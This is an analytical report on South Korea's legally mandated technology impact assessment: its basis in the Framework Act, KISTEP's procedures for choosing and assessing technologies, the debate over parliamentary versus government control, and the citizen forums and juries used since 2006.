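# South Korea's Technology Impact Assessment: Legal Basis, Procedure and Citizen Participation

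## The legal duty and who carries it out

South Korea's technology impact assessment (기술영향평가) is an official study, done in advance, of how a new technology will affect the economy, society, culture, ethics and the environment. Article 14 of the Framework Act on Science and Technology, in force since July 2001, requires the government to conduct these studies and reflect the results in policy. The Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP), a state-funded body, carries them out for the science ministry, now the Ministry of Science and ICT. KISTEP ran a pilot in 2003, and the assessment became annual in 2011.

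### Technology assessment and its clients

The idea came from the United States. In the 1960s members of Congress feared that they were simply approving science policies and budgets the executive had drawn up, and in 1972 they set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to close the information gap between the two branches. Kang Jin-won, Kim Tae-eok and colleagues recount this history in *국회 내 PTA (Parliamentary Technology Assessment) 제도화에 대한 연구* (2013), as part of a plan for a similar office in Korea's National Assembly. Several European parliaments set up their own offices from the 1980s, usually after ten to twenty years of argument. European parliaments mostly had firmer control over their governments than Congress did, so many of their offices focused less on checking ministers and more on bringing conflicts over technology into public debate. Congress closed the OTA in 1995.

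These bodies all aim to find a technology's effects early enough to do something about them. Oh Dong-hoon, in *“한국형” 기술영향평가의 모색* (2005), distinguishes this from evaluating a research programme after it has ended and from studying how to promote a technology that the state has already decided to back. Assessment in the proper sense has to give harms the same attention as benefits.

A technology assessment office that serves a parliament helps members question ministers, but a ministry may ignore its reports. An office that serves a government has more direct access to the people who plan and fund research, but it has to judge its own employer's plans. Yeom Jae-ho of Korea University compared the two arrangements in *우리나라 기술영향 평가제도의 방향* (2000), shortly before the Korean law passed. Ko Dae-seung, a KISTEP researcher, summarises the result in *기술영향평가제도의 운영방향* (2003). Officials have the expertise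 and the data, and they can use an assessment immediately when they set research budgets. However, a centralised assessment may leave citizens little opportunity to take part, and where the state is already promoting a technology, the findings may conflict with the interests of the people affected.

### The Framework Act, clause by clause

The latest text of the Act is the Ministry of Government Legislation's *과학기술기본법* (2026), promulgated on 11 August 2026 and due to take effect on 12 February 2027. The August amendment added an article on joint research by small firms but did not change Article 14, which covers the assessment and was last marked as amended in April 2021.

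Under Article 14(1), the government must assess in advance how the development of new science and technology affects "the economy, society, culture, ethics, the environment and so on", and must reflect the results in policy. Lee Eun-kyung quoted the same words in *유럽의 참여 기술영향평가 사례와 시사점* (2001), shortly before the Act took effect, so the core duty has stood for a quarter of a century. The duty falls on the government as a whole, and the paragraph sets no deadline, penalty or test of what counts as reflecting a result in policy, so a ministry that reads a report and changes nothing could argue that it has complied.

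Article 14(2) creates a different duty, the technology level evaluation (기술수준평가), which measures how advanced Korea is in key technologies. The two duties are easy to confuse in English translation. The Act's English edition (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024) titles Article 14 "Technology Assessment and Evaluation", using "assessment" for studying a technology's effects and "evaluation" for measuring its level.

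Article 14(3), which parliament added in April 2021, requires the government to ensure that assessments can include analysis by sex and other characteristics, taking into account the nature of the technology being assessed. This qualification lets officials do little where they see no difference between groups. The same amendment added a parallel clause to the article on science statistics, which suggests a general change in how the state studies technology more than a response to any fault in the assessments. Article 14(4) leaves the scope and procedure of assessments to presidential decree.

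Article 5(3) covers science policy as a whole. It requires the government to let outside experts and organisations take part widely and to find ways to gather the public's views, in order to make policy more transparent and rational. Ko argues that decisions left to experts risk neglecting the views of citizens and interested parties, and reads this clause as the law's response to that problem. Article 20(4) lists the assessment fifth among KISTEP's tasks, after support for the state's research budget, the evaluation of research programmes and technology forecasting. Article 20(5) requires KISTEP to establish its "neutrality and objectivity" towards ministries, local governments, their subsidiary bodies and state-funded research institutes. Article 20(6) allows the government to pay all or part of KISTEP's costs.

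### What the Enforcement Decree adds

The working rules are in Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree. Ko quoted four of its paragraphs in 2003, when the first assessment was under way.

| Paragraph (2003 wording) | Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 23(1) | Target technology | A new technology of the future, or one with large technical, economic and social effects, which the science minister chooses in consultation with the ministries concerned |
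| 23(2) | Content | Effects on the convenience of daily life and on related industries; effects on the economy, society, culture, ethics and environment; ways to prevent any likely side effects |
| 23(4) | Outside participation | The assessment must widen the participation of outside experts and civic groups and gather the opinions of the general public |
| 23(6) | Follow-up | Once notified of the results, a ministry must use them in planning its research programmes, or draw up and carry out measures to minimise the negative effects |

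Ko describes a fixed reporting sequence in which KISTEP delivers the results to the science ministry. The ministry then reports them to the National Science and Technology Council, at that time the government's coordinating body for science policy, and notifies the other ministries. Those ministries' duty under 23(6) begins once they are notified.

These are the rules as they stood in 2003. The English edition of the decree from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) lists more than fifty amendments since July 2001, but Article 23 was still there in August 2024, under the title "Scope of and Procedures for Technology Assessment". The participation clause was still in place in 2015, when Kim, Jeong and Bae quoted it in *시민참여 관점에서의 기술영향평가제도 개선방안 연구* in the same words as Ko had twelve years earlier.

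The word "annual" does not appear in Article 14 or in the four paragraphs that Ko quotes, although descriptions of the system often call it an annual legal duty. Article 14(4) leaves procedure to the decree, so a binding interval would have to be set there. Otherwise, the yearly schedule rests on the ministry's own planning, which is what the early record suggests. Kim and colleagues list assessments for 2003, 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2008, then none until 2011. They describe the exercise as annual from 2011 but do not name a provision that made it so. The safest reading is that the Act requires assessment, and that yearly assessment is firmly documented as a practice from 2011 but less firmly as a rule.

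The follow-up clause is the most unusual part of the decree. Ko compares it with the American case, where OTA studies took so long that they often dealt with matters Congress had already settled, and with Europe, where the aim is to reach parliament before a debate begins. In Korea the results go straight to the ministries that plan research, which are legally required to respond. Ko thought the clause's wording mattered less than having a way to check that a ministry had used the results, which did not yet exist.

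### Why the task went to the government

The Act took years to prepare. The science ministry's programme for the public hearing on the draft, *과학기술기본법 제정 공청회* (2000), dates the start to December 1997, when a political party, the National Congress for New Politics, took up the idea of a framework act. The legal scholar Oh Jun-geun, in *과학기술기본법 제정에 대비한 과학기술 관련법령 정비방안* (2000), describes nearly ten years of difficult debate. The hearing took place on 1 June 2000. The eight listed discussants came from industry, universities, a legal research institute, a newspaper and the association of institute heads at the Daedeok research complex. None of them represented the Center for Democracy in Science and Technology, part of the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, which was campaigning that year for clauses on citizen participation and public-interest research.

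Academics and civic groups were the first to call for technology assessment in Korea. They saw it as a democratic check on a state that was pushing technology hard with little to restrain it. Kang and colleagues report that the Act of January 2001 named the government as the assessor despite these groups' objections. They also criticize the objectors' side, because Korean writers had concentrated on describing and classifying foreign models and had hardly discussed what an assessment body in Korea should do, where it should be placed or how it should work. The critics therefore had no detailed alternative to the ministry's draft statute.

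Ko's explanation is that Korea had a strong, centralised executive and a comparatively weak legislature. Ministries initiated far more legislation than legislators did, and much of the bargaining took place in private between the government and the ruling party. A law drafted in that setting made the assessment a source of information for carrying out policy, whereas an American or European law would have made it a check on the executive or a way to set the political agenda. The participation clause answered demands from civic and interest groups, but it was also meant to raise public understanding so that science policy would run smoothly. The duty to consult other ministries on the choice of technology was meant to contain rivalry between them. This is a KISTEP researcher's interpretation, not a record of what legislators said, but it fits the text of the decree well.

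Ten years later, the system's closeness to government was officially seen as its advantage. Han and Kang's *기술영향평가 대상기술 선정 지표 개발에 관한 연구* (2011) describes an assessment that the executive set up and runs, so that its results feed directly into science policy and the state can prepare for harm or controversy.

### The 2003 pilot

The first test of this design was a pilot on the convergence of nano-, bio- and information technology. The results came out late, in April 2004, and the ministry reported them to the National Science and Technology Council in July. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Democratic Labor Party then reviewed the assessment themselves and judged it poor.

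Oh, who led a team at KISTEP, sorts the complaints into three. The sharpest was that a ministry whose job was to promote science could not judge it fairly. The others were that ordinary citizens could not take part in the process, and that its purpose was unclear, since some people expected a public debate and others expected a feasibility check on research programmes. Critics also charged that the report forecast markets more than social effects. This was partly due to the decree, whose list of required content begins with the benefit to daily life and industry.

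Oh conceded much of the criticism, agreeing that the lack of public participation was regrettable and that the subject had been too vague to assess well, because nobody could say with confidence where "nano-bio-information technology" began or ended. Kim and colleagues are harsher about the reliance on experts. They call it a considerable step back from the lay panels on genetically modified food and cloning that the Korean National Commission for UNESCO had convened in 1998 and 1999, before any law required them. Both faults could be fixed under the existing law, and the ministry's plan for 2004 and 2005 already provided for an assessment committee of outside experts and a panel of citizens.

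The question of who should be in charge was harder to settle because that required a new law. Some critics wanted an independent institute. The idea also had support inside KISTEP. Ko had written in 2003 that KISTEP was still short of people and resources for the task, and that once the system was past its introductory stage, there should be a serious discussion of whether KISTEP should keep the task or a specialised body should take it over.

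### Parliament or KISTEP

Oh defended the arrangement mainly on practical grounds. The National Assembly had no body that could do the work and little interest in having one, so he thought it unwise to attack the only institution that had volunteered. He called it "very progressive" for an executive to open its own technologies to public criticism. Since the pilot, the government had moved the task to a new science and technology innovation office, which coordinated research policy but ran no research programmes of its own, and he thought this largely removed the conflict of interest. He added that even Denmark's celebrated Board of Technology belonged to the education ministry.

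The comparison with Denmark is weak. Kang and colleagues use European research to tabulate how much parliament, government, scientists and civil society each took part in such bodies, including their funding, governing boards, staff and projects. For the Danish board, the government's share was 3.3%, against 37.8% for civil society and 40% for the scientific community. The board's formal place under a ministry therefore meant little, whereas in Korea the minister chooses the subject of the assessment. The argument from the innovation office is also weaker now. Under the 2026 text of the Act, the science minister draws up the proposed division of the state's research budget and manages a fund for promoting science, so the official who decides what to assess also has a stake in the technologies.

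Kang and colleagues made the fullest case for moving the assessment to parliament. In 2013 they argued that the ministry picked a technology as it pleased and handed it to a subordinate body, which could neither collect the views of everyone affected nor influence decisions. They called the result a government-led event, which they considered rare among countries that do technology assessment. Disputes over nuclear safety, toxic humidifier disinfectants and the power-line towers at Miryang had turned technical questions into political ones, and the Assembly lacked the expertise to hold ministries to account over them. Kang and colleagues compared the situation to that of the US Congress in the 1960s.

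They proposed a bureau of sixteen people inside the National Assembly Budget Office, which already had a legal right to demand data from ministries. It would complete ten to fifteen projects a year. Assembly members, with seats divided by party strength, would choose about 70% of the subjects, and the committee or member requesting a study would pay part of its cost, to discourage frivolous requests. The other 30% would come from civil society through a separate steering committee with seats for unions, employers, local government and civic groups. They rejected a fully independent institute. Denmark's board had been the best in Europe at involving citizens, but it had weak ties to members of parliament, and in 2012 it lost its public funding and had to become a private foundation.

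The authors acknowledged that a parliamentary bureau might not survive politically. A new majority in Congress had abolished the OTA, and a Korean bureau would face a powerful executive that did not want to be checked and legislators who might see no benefit to themselves. The authors doubted that the bureau would work as designed even if the Assembly created it. Kang was a KISTEP researcher, so this was not simply a disagreement between the institute and outsiders.

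The case for KISTEP rests on continuity, direct access to the ministries that must act on the results, and the neutrality clause. The clause has legal force, and KISTEP staff can cite it if a ministry puts pressure on them. But it is a rule about conduct that nothing in Article 20 enforces, and KISTEP also helps the same ministry with the research budget and receives public money for its running costs. The clause does not cover the choice of target technology, which belongs to the minister, so even a perfectly neutral KISTEP could produce fair reports on a list that left out awkward subjects. The critics therefore have the stronger argument on independence. Their case is less clear on influence, because a parliamentary office would give up the legal duty on ministries to respond, which most other designs lack. The Assembly has not written the proposal into the Act, and the text of August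 2026 still assigns the work to KISTEP.

### The AI Basic Act's separate assessment

Since January 2026 Korea has had a second assessment with a similar name. Article 35 of the AI Basic Act requires companies that offer products or services using "high-impact" AI to make an effort to assess in advance how these affect fundamental rights. High-impact AI means systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights. The government issued guidelines for these assessments in January 2026. Companies are not strictly obliged to complete an assessment, but public bodies that want to use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have been assessed. The Framework Act, by contrast, firmly requires the government to carry out assessments and places no duty on companies. Its assessments cover a whole field of technology, often before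 products exist, and consider a much wider range of effects.

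## How a technology is chosen and assessed by experts

The Enforcement Decree leaves the choice of target technology to the science minister but specifies little about the steps before and after it, which KISTEP sets in its own plans. Liou Hwa-mei (2009), a Taiwanese scholar of technology management, describes the 2008 plan month by month in *科技評估與民主* ("Technology assessment and democracy"). KISTEP had run only four rounds by then and may have changed the procedure since, so the plan is evidence only of how the system worked in its early years.

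### From nominations to a final choice

KISTEP planned to open the 2008 cycle in mid-March by asking government bodies, research institutes and civic organisations to nominate technologies and give their reasons. It would supply them with outline reports on 100 technologies that the state classed as nationally important. A selection committee would form in mid-April, with members from the natural and social sciences, the humanities, the philosophy of science, the media, industry and civic groups. It would have until the end of April to choose the technology and propose a rough scope for the assessment.

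The committee had to apply the decree's test of novelty or large effects. It also had to favour fields the government cared about and technologies with a clear concept and clear uses.

These criteria closely follow a list that Oh published in 2005. He wanted the technology to be emerging, neither far in the future nor already mature. He also wanted it to interest several ministries, because it would then better merit the National Science and Technology Council's attention and be more likely to matter to the public. This is doubtful as a general rule, since a technology that only one ministry sponsors can do just as much harm. The technology also had to be clearly defined, a lesson from the 2003 pilot, and moderate in scope. Oh thought a debate about nuclear power, biotechnology or nanotechnology would lose focus because these subjects were too broad. KISTEP assessed nanotechnology in 2005.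 The 2008 criteria, as Liou reports them, don't limit breadth, and later choices included artificial intelligence and big data, which are at least as broad.

Ko had suggested another criterion in 2003. He thought the system should avoid subjects closely tied to the interests of one region or group while it was new, because a dispute over fairness could discredit it, and later take on technologies that had become major social issues. At the time, local residents and civic groups had stalled both a radioactive waste site and the Saemangeum land reclamation project. His advice would have protected the new system, but it would also have kept early assessments away from technologies whose harms fall on particular people, where assessment might have been most useful.

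A small survey suggests that some specialists would now put contested subjects first. Hwangbo and Park (2023), in *A Study on Technology Assessment Factors and Direction of Progress*, asked 13 engineering experts to compare six selection criteria, then converted the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The need for social consensus had the largest weight (0.426), followed by the usefulness of the results (0.229), the likelihood of conflict (0.153), the public nature of the investment (0.094) and the characteristics of the technology (0.066). The size of the social and cultural effects came last (0.032), although the decree makes large effects a ground for selection. The experts may have assumed that any serious candidate would have large effects. Thirteen people from one discipline are too few to settle how KISTEP should choose technologies.

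### How much discretion the ministry has

Ko distinguished two routes for choosing a technology. In the top-down route, the science ministry settles the subject with the other ministries that fund research. In the bottom-up route, scientists, academics and civic groups propose subjects. The procedure in the 2008 plan was mostly bottom-up, so the plan only partly supports the complaint Kang and colleagues made in 2013 that the ministry picked a technology as it pleased. The 2004–2005 round was also mostly bottom-up on paper. A candidate-selection committee collected suggestions from ministries and civic groups, and from the public over the internet.

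The ministry still had several ways to influence the result. Legally, the committee could only advise the minister. The 100 outline reports directed nominators towards technologies that the state already considered important, and the preference for fields of government concern also favoured such technologies. Liou does not say whether nominators could go outside the list, or who appointed the selection committee. Liou also mentions no duty to publish rejected nominations. Unless they were published, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had passed over an awkward subject.

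The complaint is therefore a fair description of the minister's legal power, but too strong for the 2008 procedure. The steps that limited the minister's discretion were in KISTEP's plan, not the Act, so the ministry could have strengthened or dropped them without going to parliament. Whether the complaint is fair in 2026 depends on the current plan.

### The technologies chosen since 2003

Liou takes the list of technologies chosen for 2003 to 2007 from KISTEP's 2008 plan. Hwangbo and Park name many of the technologies chosen later, up to 2021, but do not give the years. They add that synthetic biology was assessed "this year", which could mean 2022 or 2023.

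| Year | Target technology | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Convergence of nano-, bio- and information technology | Pilot |
| 2004 | None | Planning for the next round |
| 2005 | Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags; nanotechnology | Two technologies |
| 2006 | Stem cells; nanomaterials; ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday surroundings) | Three technologies |
| 2007 | Technologies for responding to climate change | One heading, covering both substitutes for fossil fuels and adaptation |
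| 2008 | Not identified | Assessment held |
| 2009–2010 | None | |
| 2011–2021 | Brain–machine interfaces; big data; unmanned vehicles; **artificial intelligence**; gene editing; virtual and augmented reality; bio-artificial organs; precision medicine; self-driving at level 4 or above | Individual years not given; list incomplete |
| 2022 or 2023 | Synthetic biology | |
| 2024–2026 | Not identified | Later than both lists |

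The row for 2011 to 2021 has nine technologies for eleven annual rounds, so at least two are missing, and more if KISTEP assessed several in one year. One of the nine could also belong to 2008. Artificial intelligence appears once, between unmanned vehicles and gene editing. The entries that can be checked against dates are in chronological order, which suggests that KISTEP assessed AI around the mid-2010s. Both lists end before the choices of 2025 and 2026.

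### The assessment committee

The assessment committee takes over once the technology has been chosen. In 2003, according to Liou, a single committee both chose the technology and assessed it. Its chair came from Seoul National University, and its nine other members included Yeom Jae-ho, who had compared parliamentary and government assessment before the Act passed; the secretary general of a green consumers' group; the president of the science journalists' association; and the head of an LG research institute.

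Three panels worked under the committee, covering science and technology, industry and economy, and society and culture. Liou reports 45 experts and lists 29 panel members with their specialities. Seventeen of the 29 were natural scientists or engineers, who filled the whole science panel and four of the ten seats on the society and culture panel. The other six seats on that panel went to two sociologists of technology, a philosopher of science, a legal scholar, a specialist in science education and a researcher in technology policy.

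Oh describes a smaller design for 2004 and 2005 that dropped the science panel. The committee would have about ten members. The minister would appoint six from people recommended by ministries, civic groups and other bodies. The others would be the heads of two subcommittees, a representative of the citizen panel and a secretary. One subcommittee would cover industry and economy and the other society and culture, each with five or six experts recommended by the main committee. The committee members would elect their own chair, but the subcommittee heads, the citizens' representative and the secretary could not stand, so the chair had to be one of the minister's six appointees. Oh does not discuss this rule, although it is directly relevant to the complaint that the ministry was judging its own work.

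Under the 2008 plan, the committee was to form in early May, again from people recommended by government bodies and civic organisations. KISTEP wanted to combine members who had done such assessments before with experts new to the task. Liou does not give the committee's size.

Ko had argued that the choice of participants should be representative, covering the relevant interests and points of view, and balanced, including every affected group, however little power it had. The 2005 and 2008 designs partly achieved representativeness by taking nominations from civic groups, but neither reserved seats for people whom the technology might harm, such as workers who handle nanomaterials.

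### How the experts identify and weigh effects

The committee would do the main work in three stages from May to October. It first studied the state of the technology, forecast its markets and described the society that might result. It then identified and analysed the most important economic, social, environmental and ethical issues. A citizen forum considered the same technology from May to September and sent its views to the committee. In the third stage, the committee proposed changes to laws and institutions to increase the benefits and reduce the side effects.

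According to Ko, assessors should first describe the technology together with the others it depends on or competes with. Microchips, for example, need very pure silicon, clean rooms and photolithography, and discussing satellite broadcasting would be pointless without mentioning cable. The assessors should then ask what the benefits are and who receives them. Ko warns against measuring usefulness by sales, because a technology that reduces pollution may be valuable to society and still fail in the market without public support. The assessors should also ask who or what would be harmed, and consider every foreseeable effect, since people will disagree about which ones count. Finally, they should examine possible policies, including whether a proposed control would work.

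Oh's list of questions gives more attention to economics. It covers who would pay for the technology and whether another option could achieve the same result for less. It also covers how the technology would affect the organisation of work, personal relationships and the physical environment, and whether any side effect would be impossible to remove. Oh wanted the assessors to turn these general questions into specific points of dispute before they began, so that the discussion would have a clear focus.

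Neither author offers a formula for weighing benefits against harms. Ko asks assessors to avoid two errors: overstating the benefits until they cancel out the harms and the technology goes unchallenged, and exaggerating the harms until they block a technology the country needs. He also thinks it would be wrong to use the results either to justify a government research programme or to slow one down. His position leaves assessors without a clear way to recommend that a project stop. The third stage of the 2008 plan has the same limitation, because increasing benefits and reducing side effects both assume that development will go ahead.

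The 2005 design relied on discussion to settle disagreements among experts. The subcommittees would present their findings, and the main committee would review and adjust them until it reached agreement. KISTEP would prepare the detailed plan, supply material and handle the administration, without steering the discussion. Oh mentions the alternative of publishing majority and minority opinions under their authors' names, as the Supreme Court does. Ministries could then have judged much better how firm a finding was. An agreed text can hide a serious split, especially over ethics, where more data may not resolve the disagreement.

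Outsiders could comment on the findings at public meetings. The hearing on RFID, on 9 November 2005, lasted two and a half hours. Three leading members of the committee presented the results, and seven invited speakers responded, including an information-rights campaigner, a newspaper journalist and a director of an IT company. Liou nevertheless considers the hearing mainly an event for experts. The 2008 plan added a hearing for ministries, experts and interested parties during the assessment, but kept the open discussion in November. The final report was due in November or December, so the committee would have had a few weeks at most to act on what it heard there. Liou says the report went to a presidential advisory council, whereas Ko and Oh say it went to the National Science and Technology Council.

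### Do the assessors' backgrounds matter?

Hwangbo and Park looked for factors that assessments of unfinished technologies should consider beyond the usual ones. They derived three from earlier research, focus groups and interviews with experts: technological understanding, professionalism and gender characteristics. They tested these on a Korean technology for immersive, body-sensing interaction, which the state had funded with about 10 billion won a year since 2010. Between November 2018 and January 2019, 424 members of the public answered a 53-item questionnaire, mostly on five-point scales. Hwangbo and Park recruited people who were convenient to reach and kept 335 usable questionnaires, from 137 men and 198 women.

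The three factors are narrower than their names suggest. Understanding measured how well respondents said they knew the technology, professionalism whether their field was engineering, and gender characteristics whether they were men or women. The study acknowledges that this last measure is crude. It therefore shows how people with different backgrounds judge one technology, but does not measure how the technology affects different people.

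Respondents who knew the technology in detail rated its impact at 4.16 on average, compared with 3.27 among those who did not know it at all. Engineers and non-engineers rated its benefits similarly, but engineers rated its harms lower (2.78 versus 3.15). Women rated the harms higher than men did (3.13 versus 2.91) and gave slightly lower scores to indirect benefits such as enjoyment and happiness.

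In regressions, which estimate the influence of each factor while holding the others constant, understanding had the clearest link with perceived impact, although the three factors together explained only about 20% of the variation. The regression for harms is unreliable. Its coefficients are identical to those for indirect benefits, which looks like a copying error. They also imply that people who understand the technology better see more harm in it, but those who knew it in detail gave it the lowest average harm score, 2.75.

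The difference between engineers and others is the most useful result for KISTEP. If it also holds among experts, a committee with many engineers will tend to find fewer harms. Engineers and natural scientists made up more than half of the panel members Liou lists for 2003. But the difference was about a third of a point, in a convenience sample, on a single technology. It is a reason to watch the mix of disciplines on a committee, but only weak evidence that any particular assessment was biased.

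The 2021 amendment was meant to make it possible to analyse effects by sex in assessments. Hwangbo and Park write that this is now happening, but they do not identify an assessment that contains such an analysis, so the practice is much less clear than the legal basis.

### Whether the choice comes early enough

The Act calls for assessment "in advance". Ko's reason for this is that money already spent on research is hard to recover, however serious the harms turn out to be. He wanted the assessment to come before research began in earnest, although he thought one made during development could still reduce the damage. An assessment can also come too early, as the pilot's vague subject showed. Oh preferred emerging technologies in an attempt to avoid assessing too early or too late.

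The technologies chosen in the early years were mostly in fields the state had already committed to. The government's 2001 science plan singled out information technology, biotechnology, nanotechnology, environmental technology, space technology and cultural technology for investment. Every technology that KISTEP is known to have assessed from 2003 to 2007 falls within these fields. Some were already close to daily life. Liou describes the RFID assessment as dealing with uses such as entry cards and the tracking of goods, and mentions a Samsung washing machine that used nano-sized silver. Assessments at this stage could still influence safety rules, privacy protection and the choice of applications, but they came too late to affect the decision to invest in the field.

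A single assessment also goes out of date. Hwangbo and Park point out that findings on an unfinished technology will keep changing as the technology does, and they cite earlier research that recommends regular reviews during development. KISTEP instead moves on to new subjects each cycle. Among the subjects whose years are known, only nanotechnology was chosen again, as nanomaterials in 2006.

Ko proposed a more direct solution to the problem of timing. Once the system was established, every state research programme above a certain size would undergo an assessment while it was still being planned. That would have linked the assessment to the spending decision, and no committee would have had to guess which technology was at the right stage. But the people planning each programme, who had the strongest interest in a favourable result, would have carried out the assessment themselves, following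 a manual.

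## How citizens take part

Citizens did not take part in the 2003 pilot, and KISTEP first included them in 2006. In 2011, after trying two foreign models, it settled on the citizen forum (시민포럼), a group of about fifteen members of the public who discuss the target technology and give their views to the assessment committee. The participation clause in the Enforcement Decree does not specify a format.

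### From expert panels to the citizen forum

Lee and Jin describe the two models in *Technology and Citizens*. Denmark developed the consensus conference in the late 1980s. A small lay panel studies the subject, questions experts at a public meeting, writes a report that all its members can accept and presents it to the press. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, designed the citizens' jury in the early 1970s. About fifteen randomly chosen people hear expert witnesses for four or five days and then vote on recommendations.

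In 2005, Oh doubted that Korea could adopt either model unchanged. He argued that lay people alone could hardly reach conclusions about technical questions, and preferred a plan that paired them with the experts. Under this plan, KISTEP would recruit about ten citizens over the internet and through civic groups. They would discuss the findings of the expert subcommittees, attend subcommittee meetings if necessary, and run their own proceedings. Through their representative on the assessment committee, they would have had a direct say in the final text.

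Chang and Han report in *A Critical Assessment of Public Participation in Science and Technology in Korea* that the panel never met. Kim and colleagues, who trace the formats up to 2014, do not mention a committee seat for citizens in any later year. The table combines the two accounts.

| Year | Target technology | Public participation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Convergence of nano-, bio- and information technology | Civic-group representatives on expert panels | First assessment |
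| 2005 | RFID; nanotechnology | Civic groups on the committee that selects the technology | KISTEP planned a citizen panel but did not hold it |
| 2006 | Ubiquitous computing | Citizen open forum, similar to a consensus conference | First lay panel; the year's other two assessments had none |
| 2007 | Responses to climate change | Citizen open forum | Same format |
| 2008 | National response to pandemics | Citizens' jury | Random selection replaced open recruitment |
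| 2011 | Brain–machine interfaces | Citizen forum | Replaced the jury |
| 2012 | Big data | Citizen forum and online comments | Online channel added |
| 2013 | Smart networks; 3D printing | Citizen forum, online comments and a public debate | Debate added |
| 2014 | Unmanned vehicles; very tall buildings | Citizen forum | Site visits added |

The government asked the Center for Democracy in Science and Technology to evaluate the 2006 forum. The Center was the civic group that had campaigned for participation before the Act passed. In its report, which Chang and Han summarise, it welcomed the forum as the first participatory technology assessment the government had organised, and found that the panel had learned a great deal.

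The rest of the report was mostly critical. Ubiquitous computing was too broad and abstract a subject for a lay panel. There was too little publicity, so few people applied and the organisers could not put together a balanced group. The members had too little time to understand the subject, the briefing papers were inadequate and some of the experts were high-handed. The forum's role in the official assessment was also unclear. KISTEP used the same format again in 2007, on a subject at least as broad.

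### The citizens' jury of 2008

For the 2008 assessment, the ministry and KISTEP commissioned the Center to organise citizen participation. The subject was Korea's system for responding to a pandemic, which the project team narrowed to avian influenza. The Center chose a jury because it distrusted open recruitment. A member of a pro-nuclear housewives' group had applied to its 2004 consensus conference on nuclear power without mentioning her membership, and the organisers discovered it only at her interview.

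Lee and Jin report that a survey company phoned 5,500 people in Seoul and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi, since the budget did not allow a national sample. Of these, 118 were willing to take part. The company grouped them by demographic characteristics and sent the team a list of 59, from which the team drew 16 at random. Two men dropped out, leaving eight women and six men aged 22 to 70, among them a nursery teacher, an estate agent, a physiotherapist and a student. The organisers paid each participant US$400.

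Random selection made it much harder for anyone to join in order to promote a cause. But only about 2% of the people contacted agreed to take part, so the jury still consisted of people willing to give up two weekends, which Lee and Jin consider unavoidable.

The jury met at a Seoul hotel on 30–31 August and 6–7 September. Eight experts from the health authorities, universities and non-governmental organisations gave evidence and answered questions, and experts with opposing views spoke on the same issues. Although the jurors controlled their answers, they had little control over the agenda because the project team and its advisers had already written the four questions: how likely a pandemic was, how ready Korea was, how to improve the response system, and how to increase public understanding of it and confidence in it.

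The jurors reduced 47 proposals for improvement to 25 and then voted. Each juror had 13 votes, could give at most five to any one proposal, and could cast up to five vetoes. The most popular proposal, with 17 of the 182 votes, was stricter regulation of antibiotics and growth hormones in poultry. Stocking treatment drugs for at least 20% of the population received ten votes. The jury thought a pandemic fairly unlikely, at 1.79 on a scale from 0 to 4, but rated Korea's readiness in vaccines and treatment at only 0.86.

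Voting records disagreements that a consensus report may hide. But it leaves policymakers with a long list of preferences, which is less likely to influence public opinion than a single shared position.

Thirteen of the fourteen jurors said afterwards that they had known little or nothing about the subject beforehand. Twelve said their knowledge had increased very much, and twelve said their views had changed. Lee and Jin conclude that ordinary people can deal with complex technical policy if the process gives them enough support. One of them managed the project and led the discussions, and most of the evidence comes from the jurors' own answers on the last day. This evidence shows fairly well that the jurors learned and took the task seriously, but it shows little about the quality of their recommendations, which did not bind the government.

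### How the citizen forum works

When assessments resumed in 2011, KISTEP returned to open recruitment. Hwang's *'Precision Medicine' Technology Impact Assessment... Discussion on the Era of Customized Healthcare*, an Asia Economy article based on the ministry's announcement of 30 June 2020, describes that year's procedure. The ministry named the target technology and invited citizens to apply from 1 to 14 July through its website or KISTEP's. The forum was to meet four times over two months.

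Forums have about fifteen members. Kim and colleagues report that the five forums held from 2011 to 2014 together had 80 members and that KISTEP had difficulty filling the places. About half of the members were university students in their twenties, and people from Seoul and Gyeonggi were heavily overrepresented. The 2008 jury, by contrast, was chosen for a mix of sexes, ages and places of residence, but only within Seoul and Gyeonggi.

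Scientists explain the technology to the members, who then discuss the issues it raises. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hwang says how long the meetings last, who chairs them or what reading material the members receive. These details matter because poor reading material and overbearing experts were among the main faults of the 2006 forum.

The forum's opinions then go to the assessment committee, which treats them as reference material. Kim and colleagues mention no requirement for the committee to adopt any of these opinions or explain why it rejected one. KISTEP describes the process as two parallel assessments, in which the forum provides public discussion and the committee provides expert analysis for policy. Kim and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the forum only supplements the committee's work.

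People who do not join the forum have been able to send comments online since the 2012 assessment of big data. In 2020 KISTEP accepted comments on its website from 1 July to 8 October, just over three months, compared with the two months planned for the forum. The website is open to far more people than a forum of fifteen, but it collects opinions that people already hold, whereas forum members can question experts and change their minds.

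The public debate near the end of the assessment is a third way for citizens to take part. Kim and colleagues date this debate to 2013, although the 2005 hearing on RFID had much the same form.

### The 2020 forum on precision medicine

Precision medicine uses a patient's genes, clinical data and habits to choose the best way to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. In 2020, research in the field focused mainly on cancer and rare diseases. The subject suited a citizen forum better than ubiquitous computing had, because people can easily relate the benefits and risks to their own lives. A patient may receive better treatment but must hand over very personal data.

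The public debate followed on 6 November, and the ministry streamed it on YouTube and Naver TV because of the coronavirus. According to Hwang (2020), in *Public Discussion on Technology Impact Assessment of 'Precision Medicine'*, Kim Jong-il of Seoul National University, a member of the assessment committee, would explain the technology, and the committee's chair, Lee Sang-wook of Hanyang University, would present the results. The seven discussants would include experts from the assessment and representatives of the citizen forum, so forum members could comment in public on what the committee had written.

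By then the committee and the forum had stressed the need for large collections of genomic data and for cooperation and communication among the groups involved. They had also raised concerns about the misuse of information and leaks of personal data. These concerns conflict with the call for large collections, since a larger collection would make any leak more serious.

Hwang attributes all of these points to the committee and the forum together, so readers cannot tell whether the citizens raised the privacy concerns, supported the experts on genomic data, or both. The ministry planned to revise the results after the debate and then report them to the National Science and Technology Advisory Council. Even if one of these points appeared in the final report, it might not have come from the citizens. Readers could trace the citizens' influence only if KISTEP published the forum's own opinions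 with the committee's response to each.

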